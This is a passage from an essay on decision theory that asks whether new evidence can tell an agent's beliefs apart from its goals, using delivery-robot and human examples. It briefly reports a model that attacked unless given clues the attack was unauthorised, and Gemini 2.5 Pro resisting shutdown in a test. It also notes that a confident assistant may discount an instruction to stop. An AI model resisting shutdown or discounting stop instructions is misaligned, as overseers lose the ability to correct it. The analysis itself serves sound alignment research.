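Instrumental goals often change with evidence. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the example of someone choosing between two lottery tickets that a seller is holding, one in each hand. At first she doesn't care which she gets. Then she learns that the left-hand ticket is the winner, and she wants that one. Her preference for the left-hand ticket is derived from her preference for winning and her belief about the tickets. Her preference for winning is fundamental, at least by comparison, and it hasn't changed.

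One remedy is to apply the test only to fundamental preferences, but the observer then has to know which preferences are fundamental, which is much of what the test was supposed to reveal. In Savage's theory, whoever sets up the problem draws this distinction by listing the consequences separately from the acts. Jeffrey's theory has no such list, only a single measure of desirability for every proposition. Strohmaier and Messerli draw the distinction within the agent's mind, counting a preference as fundamental if no other preference, combined with the agent's beliefs, produces or justifies it. This definition is sensible, but applying it takes some knowledge of how the agent's mental states depend on one another.

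An experimenter who can observe only behaviour can keep presenting evidence and see which preferences survive. This method will wrongly count some instrumental goals as final goals. A charged battery is useful to a drone for almost any purpose, so hardly any evidence will stop the drone from wanting one. To show that the drone doesn't want charge for its own sake, the experimenter would have to convince it that charge had become useless.

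Some desires disappear when a person learns that they aren't being met. Sobel and Copp describe Sue, who says she supports the 49ers, an American football team, but switches to another team whenever her current one starts losing. She stops wanting the 49ers to win when she sees that they aren't winning, so by Smith's definition she never wanted them to win and only believed that they would.

Perhaps Sue really wants to support whoever wins, and that desire never changes. Sobel and Copp reply that she can satisfy it only by sincerely wanting a particular team to win, so evidence still destroys a real desire. Another idea, from Smith, is that people who want something will buy tickets in a lottery that offers it as a prize. But Sue wanted the 49ers to win a fair contest, which a lottery can't provide.

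Sue is easy to confuse with an agent that has merely given up. A delivery robot that learns its load is already soaked will stop covering it, because covering no longer does any good. Its utilities haven't changed, and it will accept a free dry replacement if someone offers one. Sue, once she has changed sides, wouldn't help the 49ers even if she could. So an experimenter who sees a system abandon a goal should try making the goal attainable again, if possible.

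Desires can lapse on good news as well. In Plato's *Symposium*, Socrates claims that nobody can desire what he already has, and Jeffrey's theory agrees. It measures how welcome the news of a proposition would be, and nobody welcomes news they already know. Suppose a robot thinks its delivery is equally likely to be on time or late, and gives these a desirability of 1 and −1. The probability-weighted average is 0, as Jeffrey's theory requires. When the robot becomes 90% sure of being on time, the average must still be 0, so the two values become 0.2 and −1.8:

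0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−1.8) = 0

The desirability of punctuality has fallen from 1 to 0.2, although the robot cares about it as much as before. In a well-known argument about desire, the philosopher David Lewis assumed that learning a proposition does not change its desirability. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that this assumption contradicts the theory he was using.

The difference between the two values is 2 both before and after the evidence. If evidence changes only the probabilities, it shifts the values of all complete outcomes by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. The proposal therefore loses little if it relies on differences in value, rather than the values themselves, among outcomes that the system still considers possible.

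### Beliefs that evidence leaves alone

Sobel and Copp use Jim, whose belief that 2 + 2 = 4 is unshakable, to show that some beliefs don't respond to any perception. They add two believers who are merely stubborn. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. Nicole grants that the existence of evil makes it look as though there is no God, but remains sure that there is one. If whatever resists evidence counted as a goal, all three beliefs would be misclassified as desires.

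The other half of Smith's definition, that a desire disposes someone to bring about what they desire, helps with these cases because Jim makes no effort to keep arithmetic true. An experimenter could therefore count an unshakeable state as a goal only if the system works to make its content true. This test doesn't help with matters the system can't influence. Fred can't change the weather, so he may do the same things about it whether he has a fixed belief that it will stay dry or a fixed wish that it would. His other behavior may still distinguish the two, since he probably has the belief if he leaves his umbrella at home.

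Other philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by how a state *should* respond to evidence. Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues for an account of this kind, on which the difference between beliefs and desires is normative. On such an account, Fred's conviction is a belief because he ought to give it up when he sees the clouds. Sobel and Copp think the earlier problem comes back, since defenders of such an account still have to say what kind of perception ought to drive out a belief, and whether the person must accept that perception first. An experimenter would also have to find a standard for how a network should respond to evidence, since the network's behaviour shows only how it does respond.

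Even perfectly open-minded agents have beliefs that they don't update. The careful drone revised its belief about the doorstep using figures for how often its camera reports asphalt, but it didn't revise those figures. Taken literally, the proposal would count the drone's trust in its camera among its goals.

An experimenter can show that this trust is a belief by giving the drone a maintenance log listing the camera as faulty. The drone then trusts the camera less, by an amount that depends on how reliable it thinks such logs are. Evidence about the logs could change that assumption too, but every update depends on some assumption that it leaves unchanged. The last of these is the prior, the agent's probabilities before it has seen any evidence.

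A commenter under Dai's post made the same point against the claim that values are what stays fixed. In expected utility theory, the utility function and the prior both stay fixed, and only the agent's knowledge changes. An experimenter who keeps everything that no possible evidence would change therefore ends up with a prior and a utility function together. An observer can divide that pair into belief and goal in more than one way, as in the example of the two robots with different rain stakes. Whether new evidence can ever settle the division is a separate question.

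Priors may not stay fixed in practice. *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* compares a model in which only an agent's information changes with one in which its prior beliefs change too, while its fundamental desires remain constant. With the second model, an observer can tell prior beliefs from desires by seeing which change. But this model makes it harder to show that a goal has changed, because the observer can attribute almost any surprising choice to a change in the prior.

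### Learning what one values

People often don't know how much they will like something until they try it. *Preference Discovery*, an economics study, considers agents who know every objective feature of the goods but still have to learn their own tastes. It cites evidence that people predict their enjoyment fairly well when an experience is familiar and immediate, but make systematic errors in forecasting their happiness more generally.

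Suppose a woman who has never eaten oysters thinks there is a 40% chance that she will love them, which would be worth 10, and a 60% chance that she will hate them, which would be worth −5. Trying one has an expected value of

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−5) = 1

so she tries one. She hates it and never orders oysters again. Her preference has reversed, but the proposal can treat her taste as a fact about the world that she was unsure of. The goal that stays fixed is then a more general one, such as enjoying her food, and the oyster only taught her what serves it.

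Moving the goal up a level like this is a problem because it can explain any apparent change of goal as learning. Dietrich and List imagine a capitalist businessman who survives a plane crash and decides to devote his life to charity. Someone could say that the crash taught him what he had valued all along. Dietrich and List find such explanations unsatisfying and offer a model in which preferences change without any learning.

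In their model, each option has a value on several dimensions, but only some of these dimensions motivate the agent at a given time. An option's utility is the sum of its values on the motivating dimensions. Suppose one wine scores 3 for sweetness and 1 for acidity, and another scores 2 for sweetness and 4 for acidity. A drinker motivated only by sweetness prefers the first wine, by 3 to 2. If acidity starts to matter to her as well, she prefers the second, by 6 to 4, even though she may have known both wines' acidity from the start.

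Dietrich and List point out that dimensions can also stop mattering. A poor person who becomes rich may lose interest in how a policy affects the poor. If she has forgotten nothing and learned nothing that bears on the policy, learning can't explain the change. The value of each position on each dimension stays fixed in the model, but this is no longer the agent's current goal and is closer to a catalogue of goals the agent could have.

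This matters for experiments on language models, because a message meant to inform a model may also draw its attention to information it already had. The clues that an attack was unauthorised, which made Claude Opus 4.7 attack less often, could have worked either way. Researchers can check by asking a model for the relevant facts before they send the message. If its answers are correct and the message still changes its choice, the message probably did something other than inform it.

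Knowledge can also undermine the concepts in which someone states a goal. Suppose a physician wants to balance her patients' humours, the four bodily fluids that doctors once held responsible for health, and then learns that the theory is false. If she wanted the balance for the sake of her patients' health, it was an instrumental goal and she can drop it. If she wanted it for its own sake, her utility function assigns values to states of the humours, not to states of hormones or bacteria. She might conclude that nothing she wanted was ever possible, or she might adopt the nearest modern equivalent, perhaps a balanced blood chemistry. The discovery doesn't determine which she should do. An assistant trained to satisfy its users is in a similar position when it learns that many of them are other programs.

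Under Strohmaier and Messerli's account, applied to Savage's theory, a change in the set of possible consequences is a fundamental preference change, even if the agent's ranking of the old consequences stays the same. By that standard, evidence has changed the physician's goal. Defending the proposal by insisting that only goals that survive such discoveries were real goals would repeat the argument about the dog. A better fix is to state goals in terms of things the system can recognise under either theory, such as whether the patient gets out of bed. The risk is that a system may satisfy a goal defined by what it can observe by changing the observations, as a physician could by removing the beds.

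### Two readings of an instruction

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book an evening train, then writes, "Make it 9 am," and the assistant books the morning train. Its goal may have been to give the user what she wants all along, and the message was evidence about what that is. Or the message may have replaced one goal with another. The same two explanations are possible for the test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting shutdown after researchers clarified the prompt. The model may have learned from the new line what the researchers wanted, or the line may have given it a new priority.

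The readings come apart when an instruction is probably a mistake. Suppose the assistant has seen the user's calendar and is 99% sure that she needs the morning train, and that users type "pm" for "am", or the reverse, 2% of the time. She writes "9 pm". The probability that she wants the morning train is now

(0.99 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.67

An assistant that treats the message as evidence still considers the morning more likely, so it should book the morning train or, better, ask. If the message instead sets the assistant's goal, it books the evening train without asking.

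However, an assistant could also have the permanent goal of doing whatever the latest instruction literally says. It would book the evening train too, and it would treat the message as evidence of what the latest instruction is. In the same way, an observer can rewrite any rule for turning messages into goals as a single fixed goal that mentions messages. The experiment can therefore show whether the assistant follows the user's wishes or her words, but not whether an instruction changed its goal in some deeper sense.

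For safety, it is useful to know whether an assistant follows a user's words or her wishes, and both carry risks. Anyone who can insert text into the conversation can redirect an assistant that follows words. An assistant that follows wishes is harder to redirect, but the more confident it is about what the user wants, the less weight it gives her instructions, including an instruction to stop.

### Agents without two parts

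In some systems, beliefs and goals may not be separate. One commenter under Dai's post considers a weight on a spring, which returns to its resting position when someone pulls it away. The force in the spring both carries the information that the weight is out of place and moves it back, so evidence can't change the information without also changing what moves the weight.

Dai described a case with an agent more sophisticated than a spring. The agent can choose one of three boxes. One visibly contains an apple and another an orange, and both are free. The third costs a penny, and contains an apple or an orange depending on a coin toss that has already happened. If each fruit is worth the same however the coin landed, an expected-utility maximiser never pays the penny, because an average of two fruits can't be better than the better one. But an agent that cares about both possible worlds together,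 and wants an apple in one and an orange in the other, may well choose the third box. Dai, who was working on a theory of such agents called updateless decision theory, argued that this agent has no belief about which of the two worlds is real. It picks a policy for both worlds at once, so it has no probability for evidence to change.

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, merges beliefs and goals in another way. According to the theory, the brain constantly makes predictions, and some of them control the body. On this view, my arm rises because I predict that it will, and a goal is a prediction that the system holds at an artificially high probability and then makes true by acting.

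Suppose a delivery robot thinks its load has a 90% chance of staying dry if it uses the cover and a 50% chance if it doesn't, and gives itself a 25% chance of using the cover. It should then expect the load to stay dry with probability 0.6. To give the robot a goal, someone fixes that probability at 0.8. The robot's beliefs are now inconsistent, and the easiest one to change is its prediction about its own behaviour. Raising the chance of using the cover to 75% restores consistency:

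0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8

The example also shows two problems with the simple version of the theory. A robot that wanted a dry load should use the cover every time, not 75% of the time. And if someone fixes the probability at 0.95, no behaviour can achieve it, so the robot can become consistent only by changing its other beliefs, such as by overestimating how well the cover works.

The invariance test does find this robot's goal, since the prediction of a dry load is the one that evidence doesn't change. But the test would equally pick out a dogma. One way to distinguish the two is to define a goal as an event that the system expects only because it will act to bring that event about. An experimenter could then tell the system that its actions no longer make any difference. It would still expect the sun to rise, but it would stop expecting a dry load. This nearly reverses the proposal,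 because goals are now among the predictions that evidence can change.

Some researchers would replace the fixed prediction with a steady upward pull on it. Evidence holds most of the robot's beliefs in place, so a weak pull mainly affects what the robot expects itself to do, and it ends up using the cover nearly every time. Evidence does not change the pull itself, which functions much like a utility function. A strong pull also distorts the robot's other beliefs, so the separation between its beliefs and goals becomes a matter of degree. The idea does not yet have a full mathematical theory. If trained networks do work like this, wishful thinking in a model would be a reason to doubt that the test can cleanly separate its goals from its beliefs.

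Goals may also determine which differences a system represents. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) takes this idea from the seventh-century Buddhist philosopher Dharmakīrti, who held that people group things by the purposes they serve. To a thirsty person, for example, various objects count as cups because she can drink from them. The paper defines a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that the agent ranks equally form a single "telic state". If someone only wants to reach the park, every route that gets her there belongs to the same state. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass her favourite café form a separate state.

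In Amir and colleagues' account, a new goal changes how an agent represents the world, whereas on the usual view the agent first represents the world and then decides what it likes about it. A change in how a system represents its situation could therefore come from a change in either belief or goal. But Amir and colleagues keep a separate belief component. For simplicity, they assume that the agent has a fixed model of how its environment responds to its actions, and they set aside how it learns that model. Evidence could presumably change the model while the ranking stayed the same.

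Their account does give experimenters a practical reason to choose carefully what evidence they present. Someone who wants only to reach the park will walk the same way after hearing that another route passes a café. An observer who expected the news to matter might conclude that the walker hadn't believed it.

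## Whether new evidence separates belief from goal

Suppose a system accepts all the evidence an experimenter shows it, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, maximises expected utility and never changes its goal. However much evidence the experimenter presents, the system's behaviour still fits many pairs of belief and fixed goal. To single out one pair, the experimenter needs a further assumption, usually about how the system's expectations relate to the facts.

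### Why updating keeps the ambiguity

Of the two delivery robots described earlier, Robot A gives rain a probability of 0.5 and cares three times as much about a wet load as about a delay. Robot B gives rain a probability of 0.75 and cares equally about both.

It is easiest to work with the odds of rain, which are the probability of rain divided by the probability of dry weather. Robot A's odds are 1 and robot B's are 3. Bayes' rule then takes a single multiplication. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio L, which is the probability of the evidence if it rains divided by its probability if it stays dry. A robot covers its load when its odds, multiplied by the ratio of its rain stake to its dry stake, come to more than 1. After a forecast with likelihood ratio L, the conditions are

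Robot A: (1 × L) × 3 > 1

Robot B: (3 × L) × 1 > 1

Both robots therefore cover the load exactly when 3L exceeds 1. If rain is forecast on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days, L is 4 for a rain forecast and 1/4 for a dry one, so both robots cover their loads after a rain forecast and leave them uncovered after a dry one. Each further forecast multiplies both robots' odds by the same number.

Robot B starts out more confident of rain than robot A and remains so after a dry forecast, with a probability of about 0.43 against 0.2. But robot A has more to lose from a soaking, and the two effects cancel exactly, so both robots stop covering at the same strength of evidence. By varying that strength, an experimenter can find that the switch happens at L = 1/3. From this, the experimenter learns that the prior odds of rain times the stake ratio equals 3 for each robot, and more forecasts only confirm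 that product.

The same cancellation happens with any number of states. Suppose the earlier recipe has moved a factor k(s) from the utilities in each state s to its probability. Evidence E then multiplies the probability of s by P(E | s) under both pairs, which leaves

[k(s) × P(s) × P(E | s)] × [U(a, s) / k(s)] = P(s) × P(E | s) × U(a, s)

Rescaling the probabilities doesn't change the order of the actions.

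Jeffrey's theory gives the same result, because learning E only restricts the agent's ranking to propositions that include E. But the distortion between two rival pairs can change size. If we reset the scale so that E, now a certainty, has value 0, the number c in Bolker's transformation becomes c / (1 + cV(E)). For example, an optimist with c = 0.5 who gets news worth 0.5 becomes slightly less optimistic, with c = 0.4.

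This is a serious problem for the proposal that a goal is whatever evidence leaves unchanged. Robot A's stakes of 3 and 1 stay fixed while its probabilities follow Bayes' rule, but the same is true of robot B's stakes of 1 and 1 and of every other pair in the family, so the proposal can't distinguish among them. It does rule out explanations in which the utilities change, such as one where the robot never changes its mind about the weather but cares more about rain after each rain forecast.

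Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, mentions an earlier proof with a similar conclusion. An observer who knows what someone prefers now, and what they would prefer if they had one particular alternative belief, still can't uniquely determine that person's beliefs. The alternative belief could be the result of a Bayesian update.

### Readings that survive any experience

A longer record might be enough to separate a system's beliefs from its goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs, over any number of trials, which is more data than any experimenter could collect.

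To interpret the system as an agent, this observer imagines an environment that the system believes it is in and a success event that may occur at each step. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the chance that success occurs at least once in the imagined environment. The system doesn't have to know whether it has succeeded, and permissibility doesn't depend on the system's actual environment.

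McGregor and colleagues prove that every system has a permissible interpretation. If the system doesn't act randomly, the observer can imagine an environment where any departure from its behaviour makes success impossible, so that behaviour is the only optimal one. This resembles the rational planner whose only goal is to do exactly what it does. A system that acts randomly also has permissible interpretations, but none makes its behaviour the only optimal one, because that behaviour is a mixture of non-random policies that would each do just as well.

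Evidence does not eliminate these interpretations, because if one fits the system before an observation, an updated version fits afterwards. The update takes account of the system's latest action and input, as ordinary Bayesian updating would, but it also assumes that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering.

They explain the extra assumption with an example, which I'll recast with doors. A robot's goal is to succeed at least once. Its first step succeeds 90% of the time and leads to room X. Otherwise it fails and leads to room Y. The robot can't tell the rooms apart. Opening the left door would give it a second success in room X, and opening the right door would give it a first success in room Y. Its chance of at least one success is therefore 0.9 if it opens the left door and 1 if it opens the right door. The best policy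 is to always open the right door, as if the robot were certain that it was in room Y. Value-laden filtering gives it that belief, although ordinary Bayesian updating would give room X a probability of 0.9.

The observer can restore ordinary updating by attributing a different goal to the robot, one it can achieve only once. So either the robot is sure that it is in room Y, or it correctly believes that it is probably in room X but has nothing left to gain there. The earlier ambiguity between belief and stakes therefore extends to updating, since whether the robot follows Bayes' rule depends on which goal the observer attributes to it.

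The result can fail for systems with limited memory. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits and can't remember whether they have already passed one. A driver who always turns off takes the first exit, and one who never turns off misses both, so the best policy is to turn off with probability 1/2 at each exit, which succeeds a quarter of the time. After the driver passes the first exit, the updated interpretation calls for turning off with certainty, but the driver still turns off with probability 1/2.

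McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't determine which interpretation is best. They expect it will rarely be useful to suppose that a system believes it must do exactly what it does, and they suspect cognitive limits will help explain why. Their theorem shows that a complete record of a system's responses to evidence isn't enough to separate belief from goal. It leaves open what an observer could learn by also assuming that the system's beliefs match its real environment.

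### Counting the forecasts

The calculation for the two robots used only their response to each forecast. It ignored how often each forecast arrives, which is something the robots disagree about. If the forecast says "rain" on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days, the robots expect rain forecasts with these frequencies:

Robot A: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

Robot B: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

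In *Bayesian Identification*, Lu (2019) shows how to recover an agent's beliefs and state-dependent utilities from random choice, a record of how often the agent picks each option. The choices look random because the agent receives signals that the observer doesn't see, as when a loan officer interviews applicants in private. Lu proves that random choices under two informational treatments are enough to identify both beliefs and utilities, if one treatment is strictly more informative than the other. If the observer already knows how likely each signal is in each state, one treatment is enough.

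In *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, a talk abstract from UC Irvine, Lu assumes that the agent is Bayesian and that signals affect its beliefs but not its tastes. Under these assumptions, an observer who knows the agent's preferences before the signal and its random choices afterwards can work out the agent's prior, its utilities and how informative its signals are.

The robots show how this could work. Suppose the experimenter can adjust the cover so that it does more or less harm in dry weather, compared with the good it does in rain. Before any forecast, both robots cover their loads as long as this harm ratio is below 3. The experimenter then lets a robot receive forecasts in private, and proceeds as follows:

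1. Find the switching points. The robot covers after a rain forecast if the harm ratio is below 12, and after a dry forecast if it is below 0.75. The experimenter therefore sees it always cover below 0.75, sometimes cover between 0.75 and 12, and never cover above 12.
2. Work out how accurate the forecast is. Dividing 12 and 0.75 by the original switching point of 3 gives likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. The only forecast with two possible messages and these ratios is one that says "rain" on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days.
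3. Count how often the robot covers its load when the harm ratio is between 0.75 and 12. It does so on exactly the days when it hears a rain forecast. A robot whose prior probability of rain is p expects this on a fraction 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of days, so a frequency of 50% implies that p is 0.5, and a frequency of 65% implies that p is 0.75.
4. Work out the stakes. The odds times the stake ratio must equal 3, so a prior of 0.5 means that the rain stake is three times the dry stake, and a prior of 0.75 means that the stakes are equal.

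Here, the more informative treatment is the private forecasts, and the less informative one is no forecast. Tsakas describes Lu's method in similar terms. The frequency of choices shows how common each signal is overall. The observer either knows how common each signal is in each state or infers this from the two treatments.

The count helps because of a general fact about Bayesian agents. As *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* explains, an agent's expectation of its future belief must equal its present belief. If a robot expected a forecast to make it more confident of rain on average, it should be more confident already. An observer can therefore average a robot's beliefs over the forecasts that actually arrive and compare the result with its prior:

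| Share of days with a rain forecast | Average belief in rain if the prior is 0.5 | Average belief in rain if the prior is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 65% | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Each prior matches its average in only one row. Rescaling the robot's probabilities and utilities can reproduce its response to every forecast, but the rescaled beliefs will no longer average to their prior.

### Why the agent has to be calibrated

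The share of days with a rain forecast depends on the weather, not on what the robot believes. If it rains on 50% of days, any robot will hear a rain forecast on 50% of days. An observer who studies robot B in this climate will mistake it for robot A, concluding that its prior is 0.5 and that it cares three times as much about rain.

The method therefore requires the agent to be calibrated about the signals, meaning that the probabilities it assigns to them match how often they arrive. The rule that beliefs average out to the prior applies to the agent's own expectations. It need not hold for an observer with a different prior, or for the actual frequencies when the agent's expectations are wrong.

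This assumption makes it harder to find out whether a system is mistaken, which is one of the main reasons to separate beliefs from goals. The pizza drone with the bad map was miscalibrated, and a method that assumed calibration would tend to attribute its errors to strange preferences. The same problem could arise in hiring, lending and medical advice, which Lu mentions as applications. Suppose a loan officer wrongly believes that people from a certain town seldom repay their loans. An observer who assumes that the officer knows the true repayment rates may conclude that the officer dislikes people from that town.

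Calibration is still a more informative assumption than Savage's assumption of equal stakes, because there can be independent evidence for it. A robot that has received thousands of forecasts, and found out each time whether it rained, has had ample opportunity to learn how common rain is. Calibration is much harder to defend in a situation the system has never encountered.

An experimenter might hope to avoid the assumption by paying the robot to predict the forecasts. This doesn't work, because rain forecasts come mostly on rainy days, when robot A values payments three times as much. Its expected value from a payment of 1 is

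if the forecast says rain: 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.3

if the forecast says dry: 0.5 × 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.7

Robot A therefore bets as if rain forecasts had a probability of 1.3 / 2 = 0.65, which is exactly how robot B bets.

### Asking about something with no stakes

Tsakas gets around this by asking about the signal separately for each state. Robot A values money differently in rain and in dry weather, but once it is raining, a payment is worth the same to it whatever the forecast said. A bet on the forecast that pays only if it rains can therefore reveal how likely the robot thinks a rain forecast is on a rainy day. Tsakas calls a variable like the forecast a proxy, meaning that it is correlated with the state but the agent does not care about it once the state is settled.

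The main example is again the woman with the paralysed husband, whose bets on his recovery don't reveal how likely she thinks it is. Suppose that he enters a trial of a new drug, with a 50% chance of getting the drug and a 50% chance of getting a placebo. She knows the odds but not which he received. The experimenter asks her two questions, and pays her according to how accurate her answers turn out to be:

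- If he recovers, how likely is it that he had the drug? She says 0.80.
- If he stays paralysed, how likely is it that he had the drug? She says 0.40.

She has no reason to shade either answer, because each concerns a single state of his health. Let x be her probability that he recovers. Her answers have to agree with the known 50% chance that he got the drug, so

0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50

and x is 0.25. That is her probability of recovery now that he is in the trial. It combines the case where he gets the drug with the case where he doesn't:

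| | Recovers | Stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

A placebo should not change his chance of recovery. Her original belief is therefore her probability of recovery given the placebo, which is 0.05 / 0.50, or 10%.

Once the observer knows her belief, he can infer her stakes from her ordinary choices. Suppose that, outside the trial, she is indifferent between a ticket that pays $180 if the patient recovers and one that pays $40 if he doesn't. At her 10% probability of recovery, the expected payments are $18 and $36, so she must value a dollar twice as much if he recovers. An observer who assumed equal stakes would have inferred that she gave recovery a probability of about 18%.

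The method depends on four conditions:

- She doesn't care whether he had the drug, once she knows how his health turned out. This would fail if the drug had unpleasant side effects.
- Some outcome of the proxy leaves her original belief unchanged. Here it is the placebo, provided that he doesn't know he is in a trial and so can't benefit from a placebo effect.
- She accepts the stated odds of getting the drug.
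- She thinks that the drug makes a difference. If her two answers were equal, any value of x would fit them. With more than two states, her answers for the different states must be linearly independent, which means that none of them is a weighted combination of the others.

Tsakas proves that if the first three conditions hold, the observer can identify the belief if and only if the fourth holds too. The observer can check the fourth from the woman's answers, but no ordinary choices can confirm the other three. Tsakas compares this approach to the use of instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about the variable they care about with a more plausible one about another variable. Here, it is much easier to believe that the woman doesn't care which pill her husband took than that she doesn't care whether he recovers.

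If one proxy looks doubtful, the observer can try another. Tsakas suggests a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery. Another option is a doctor who has predicted recovery and is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan. A charlatan's prediction gives her no information, so it plays the same role as the placebo.

Lu's method and Tsakas's method use the same equation with different inputs. Lu's observer learns the overall frequency of a signal by watching many choices, while Tsakas's observer states the overall odds and asks the agent about each state. Tsakas's method therefore works for events that happen only once, such as an election or one man's recovery. It also only requires the woman to be right about the odds of getting the drug, which the experimenters control and can tell her. She can be wrong about the drug or her husband's chances, so the method is better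 for finding out whether an agent is mistaken. However, it depends on the agent trusting the stated odds, and an AI system that suspected the trial was fictional might not.

### Whether choices can ever be enough

Baccelli argues that no complete solution can rely on choices alone, at least for agents who can't influence the events in question. The argument uses a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs a dangerous operation. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, and a decision theorist tries to infer it from his bets. Mr Smith might react to her death in four ways:

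- He becomes cautious, and values a sum of money at its square root. Suppose he thinks the operation has a 50% chance of failing. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on some one-in-ten event that can happen only if she survives. For a prize of $9, he would rather bet that the operation fails. His bets therefore give no consistent answer about which event he thinks is more likely.
- He becomes an ascetic and prefers less money to more. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on the operation failing.
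- He is devastated, and no amount of money matters to him. He bets as if the operation could not fail.
- He is downhearted, and enjoys money half as much. If he thinks success and failure are equally likely, he bets as if success had a probability of 2/3.

The first two reactions violate Savage's axioms, so the theorist can at least see that something is wrong. But the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy every axiom, so the theorist gets a precise answer that is false. If Mrs Smith relied on it, she could agree to an operation that her husband thinks is far more dangerous than the theorist inferred from his bets.

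Baccelli prefers a remedy from the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, in which Mr Smith compares outcomes such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$100 and the operation has failed", as well as lotteries that assign stated probabilities to these outcomes. The stated probabilities replace his own beliefs, so his answers reveal only his utilities, which the theorist can then use to interpret his bets. If he is downhearted, he gives success twice the weight of failure when he bets. His answers show that money is worth twice as much to him after a success, so he must think that success and failure are equally likely.

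These comparisons are not choices, even hypothetical ones. A person with different beliefs could choose between two bets based on those beliefs, but nobody can choose between a world where the operation has certainly succeeded and one where it has certainly failed. Baccelli concludes that identifying beliefs requires evidence about preferences beyond the choices people could make.

The argument is conclusive for the downhearted husband, because his choices fit more than one pair of belief and goal. It is less conclusive when the axioms fail, since irregularities in the choices might contain useful information. Baccelli replies by imagining a person whose attitude to money differs in each of four states. The person likes money in some states and dislikes it in others, and their attitude to risk also varies. Baccelli knows of no theorem that could infer this person's beliefs from their choices,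 and conjectures that the problem is intractable in Savage's framework.

The later methods of Lu and Tsakas both use choices, but they don't refute Baccelli, because each adds an assumption that choices can't confirm, such as calibration or the absence of any stake in the proxy. They also can't help with the devastated husband. He doesn't care about payments if his wife dies, so he has no reason to answer carefully when asked about the drug in that case. Similarly, a robot that doesn't mind wasting time will cover its load whatever the forecast, so its choices won't show how often it hears each forecast. Hypothetical comparisons help a little more. They can show that Mr Smith ignores bets on failure because he wouldn't care about the money, not because he thinks failure is impossible, but they don't reveal what probability he gives it.

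Agents that don't have a single probability for each state may be easier to interpret. In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen calls the impossibility of separating beliefs from utilities a "knife-edge case" that arises because expected utility is linear in probabilities. Suppose a robot has to divide 8 tokens between rainy and dry weather, and can use only the tokens for the weather that occurs. Robot A values a token at 3 in rain and 1 in dry weather, while robot B values it at 1 in both. If both maximise expected utility and think rain is more likely than dry weather, both put all 8 tokens on rain. If they instead have no idea how likely rain is and choose the division with the best worst case, each makes itself equally well off in either weather. A single choice then distinguishes them, because robot A puts 2 tokens on rain and 6 on dry weather, which gives it 6 either way,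 while robot B puts 4 on each.

Mononen proves a general version of this result for agents that are uncertain about the relative likelihood of every pair of states that matter to them. Baccelli had claimed that the problem persists outside expected utility theory, but according to Tsakas, it persists in only some of the alternatives. The result offers little help with an ideal Bayesian system, because it applies only to agents that depart from that ideal in a particular way.

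As with the pizza drone, the right remedy depends on whether a belief or a goal causes the behaviour. Mononen's example is a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. If people find them uncomfortable, the government should have the belts redesigned, but if people think only reckless drivers crash, it should give them better information.

### When information changes tastes

Lu's second assumption was that signals affect beliefs but not tastes. *Information-dependent Utilities and Beliefs* (Dillenberger, Krishna and Sadowski, 2020) develops a model without this assumption. In the model, a person first chooses what kind of information to get and then chooses between options. How much the person values an outcome can depend on the information they chose as well as on the state of the world. For example, someone may value a success more if it came from a well-informed choice than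 if it came from pure luck.

They also describe a person who feels vindicated when the chosen information turns out to be helpful, and repudiated when it turns out to be misleading. One way to measure this is to compare the result with the best and worst results that other information would have led to:

vindication = (actual result − midpoint of best and worst) / (best − worst)

Suppose one adviser would lead an investor to a result worth 10, and another to a result worth 2. The midpoint is 6, so an investor who listens to the first adviser gets a vindication of (10 − 6) / 8 = 0.5. With the second adviser, the vindication is −0.5. The investor's total utility is the value of the result plus some multiple of the vindication.

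The model also fits cases in which a person's tastes stay the same. In the interpretation that Dillenberger and colleagues emphasise, the information someone gets today affects what they can learn later, which changes the instrumental value of their future options. An observer who doesn't know about those options could easily mistake this for a change in what the person values for its own sake.

The robots show what happens to Lu's method if tastes do change. Suppose robot A cares twice as much about a soaked load when a forecast has warned it of rain, perhaps because its designers penalise avoidable mistakes more heavily. Its stake ratio then rises from 3 to 6 after a rain forecast, so it covers its load whenever the harm ratio is below 24 rather than 12. Its other switching points remain 3 and 0.75. It is calibrated, so it hears rain forecasts on 50% of days.

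An observer who assumes that tastes are fixed divides 24 and 0.75 by 3 and gets likelihood ratios of 8 and 1/4. These imply a forecast that predicts rain on about 77% of rainy days and 10% of dry days. If 50% of forecasts are for rain, the implied prior is about 0.60 and the stake ratio is about 2. These numbers are consistent with each other, but the observer has got the forecast, the belief and the goal wrong.

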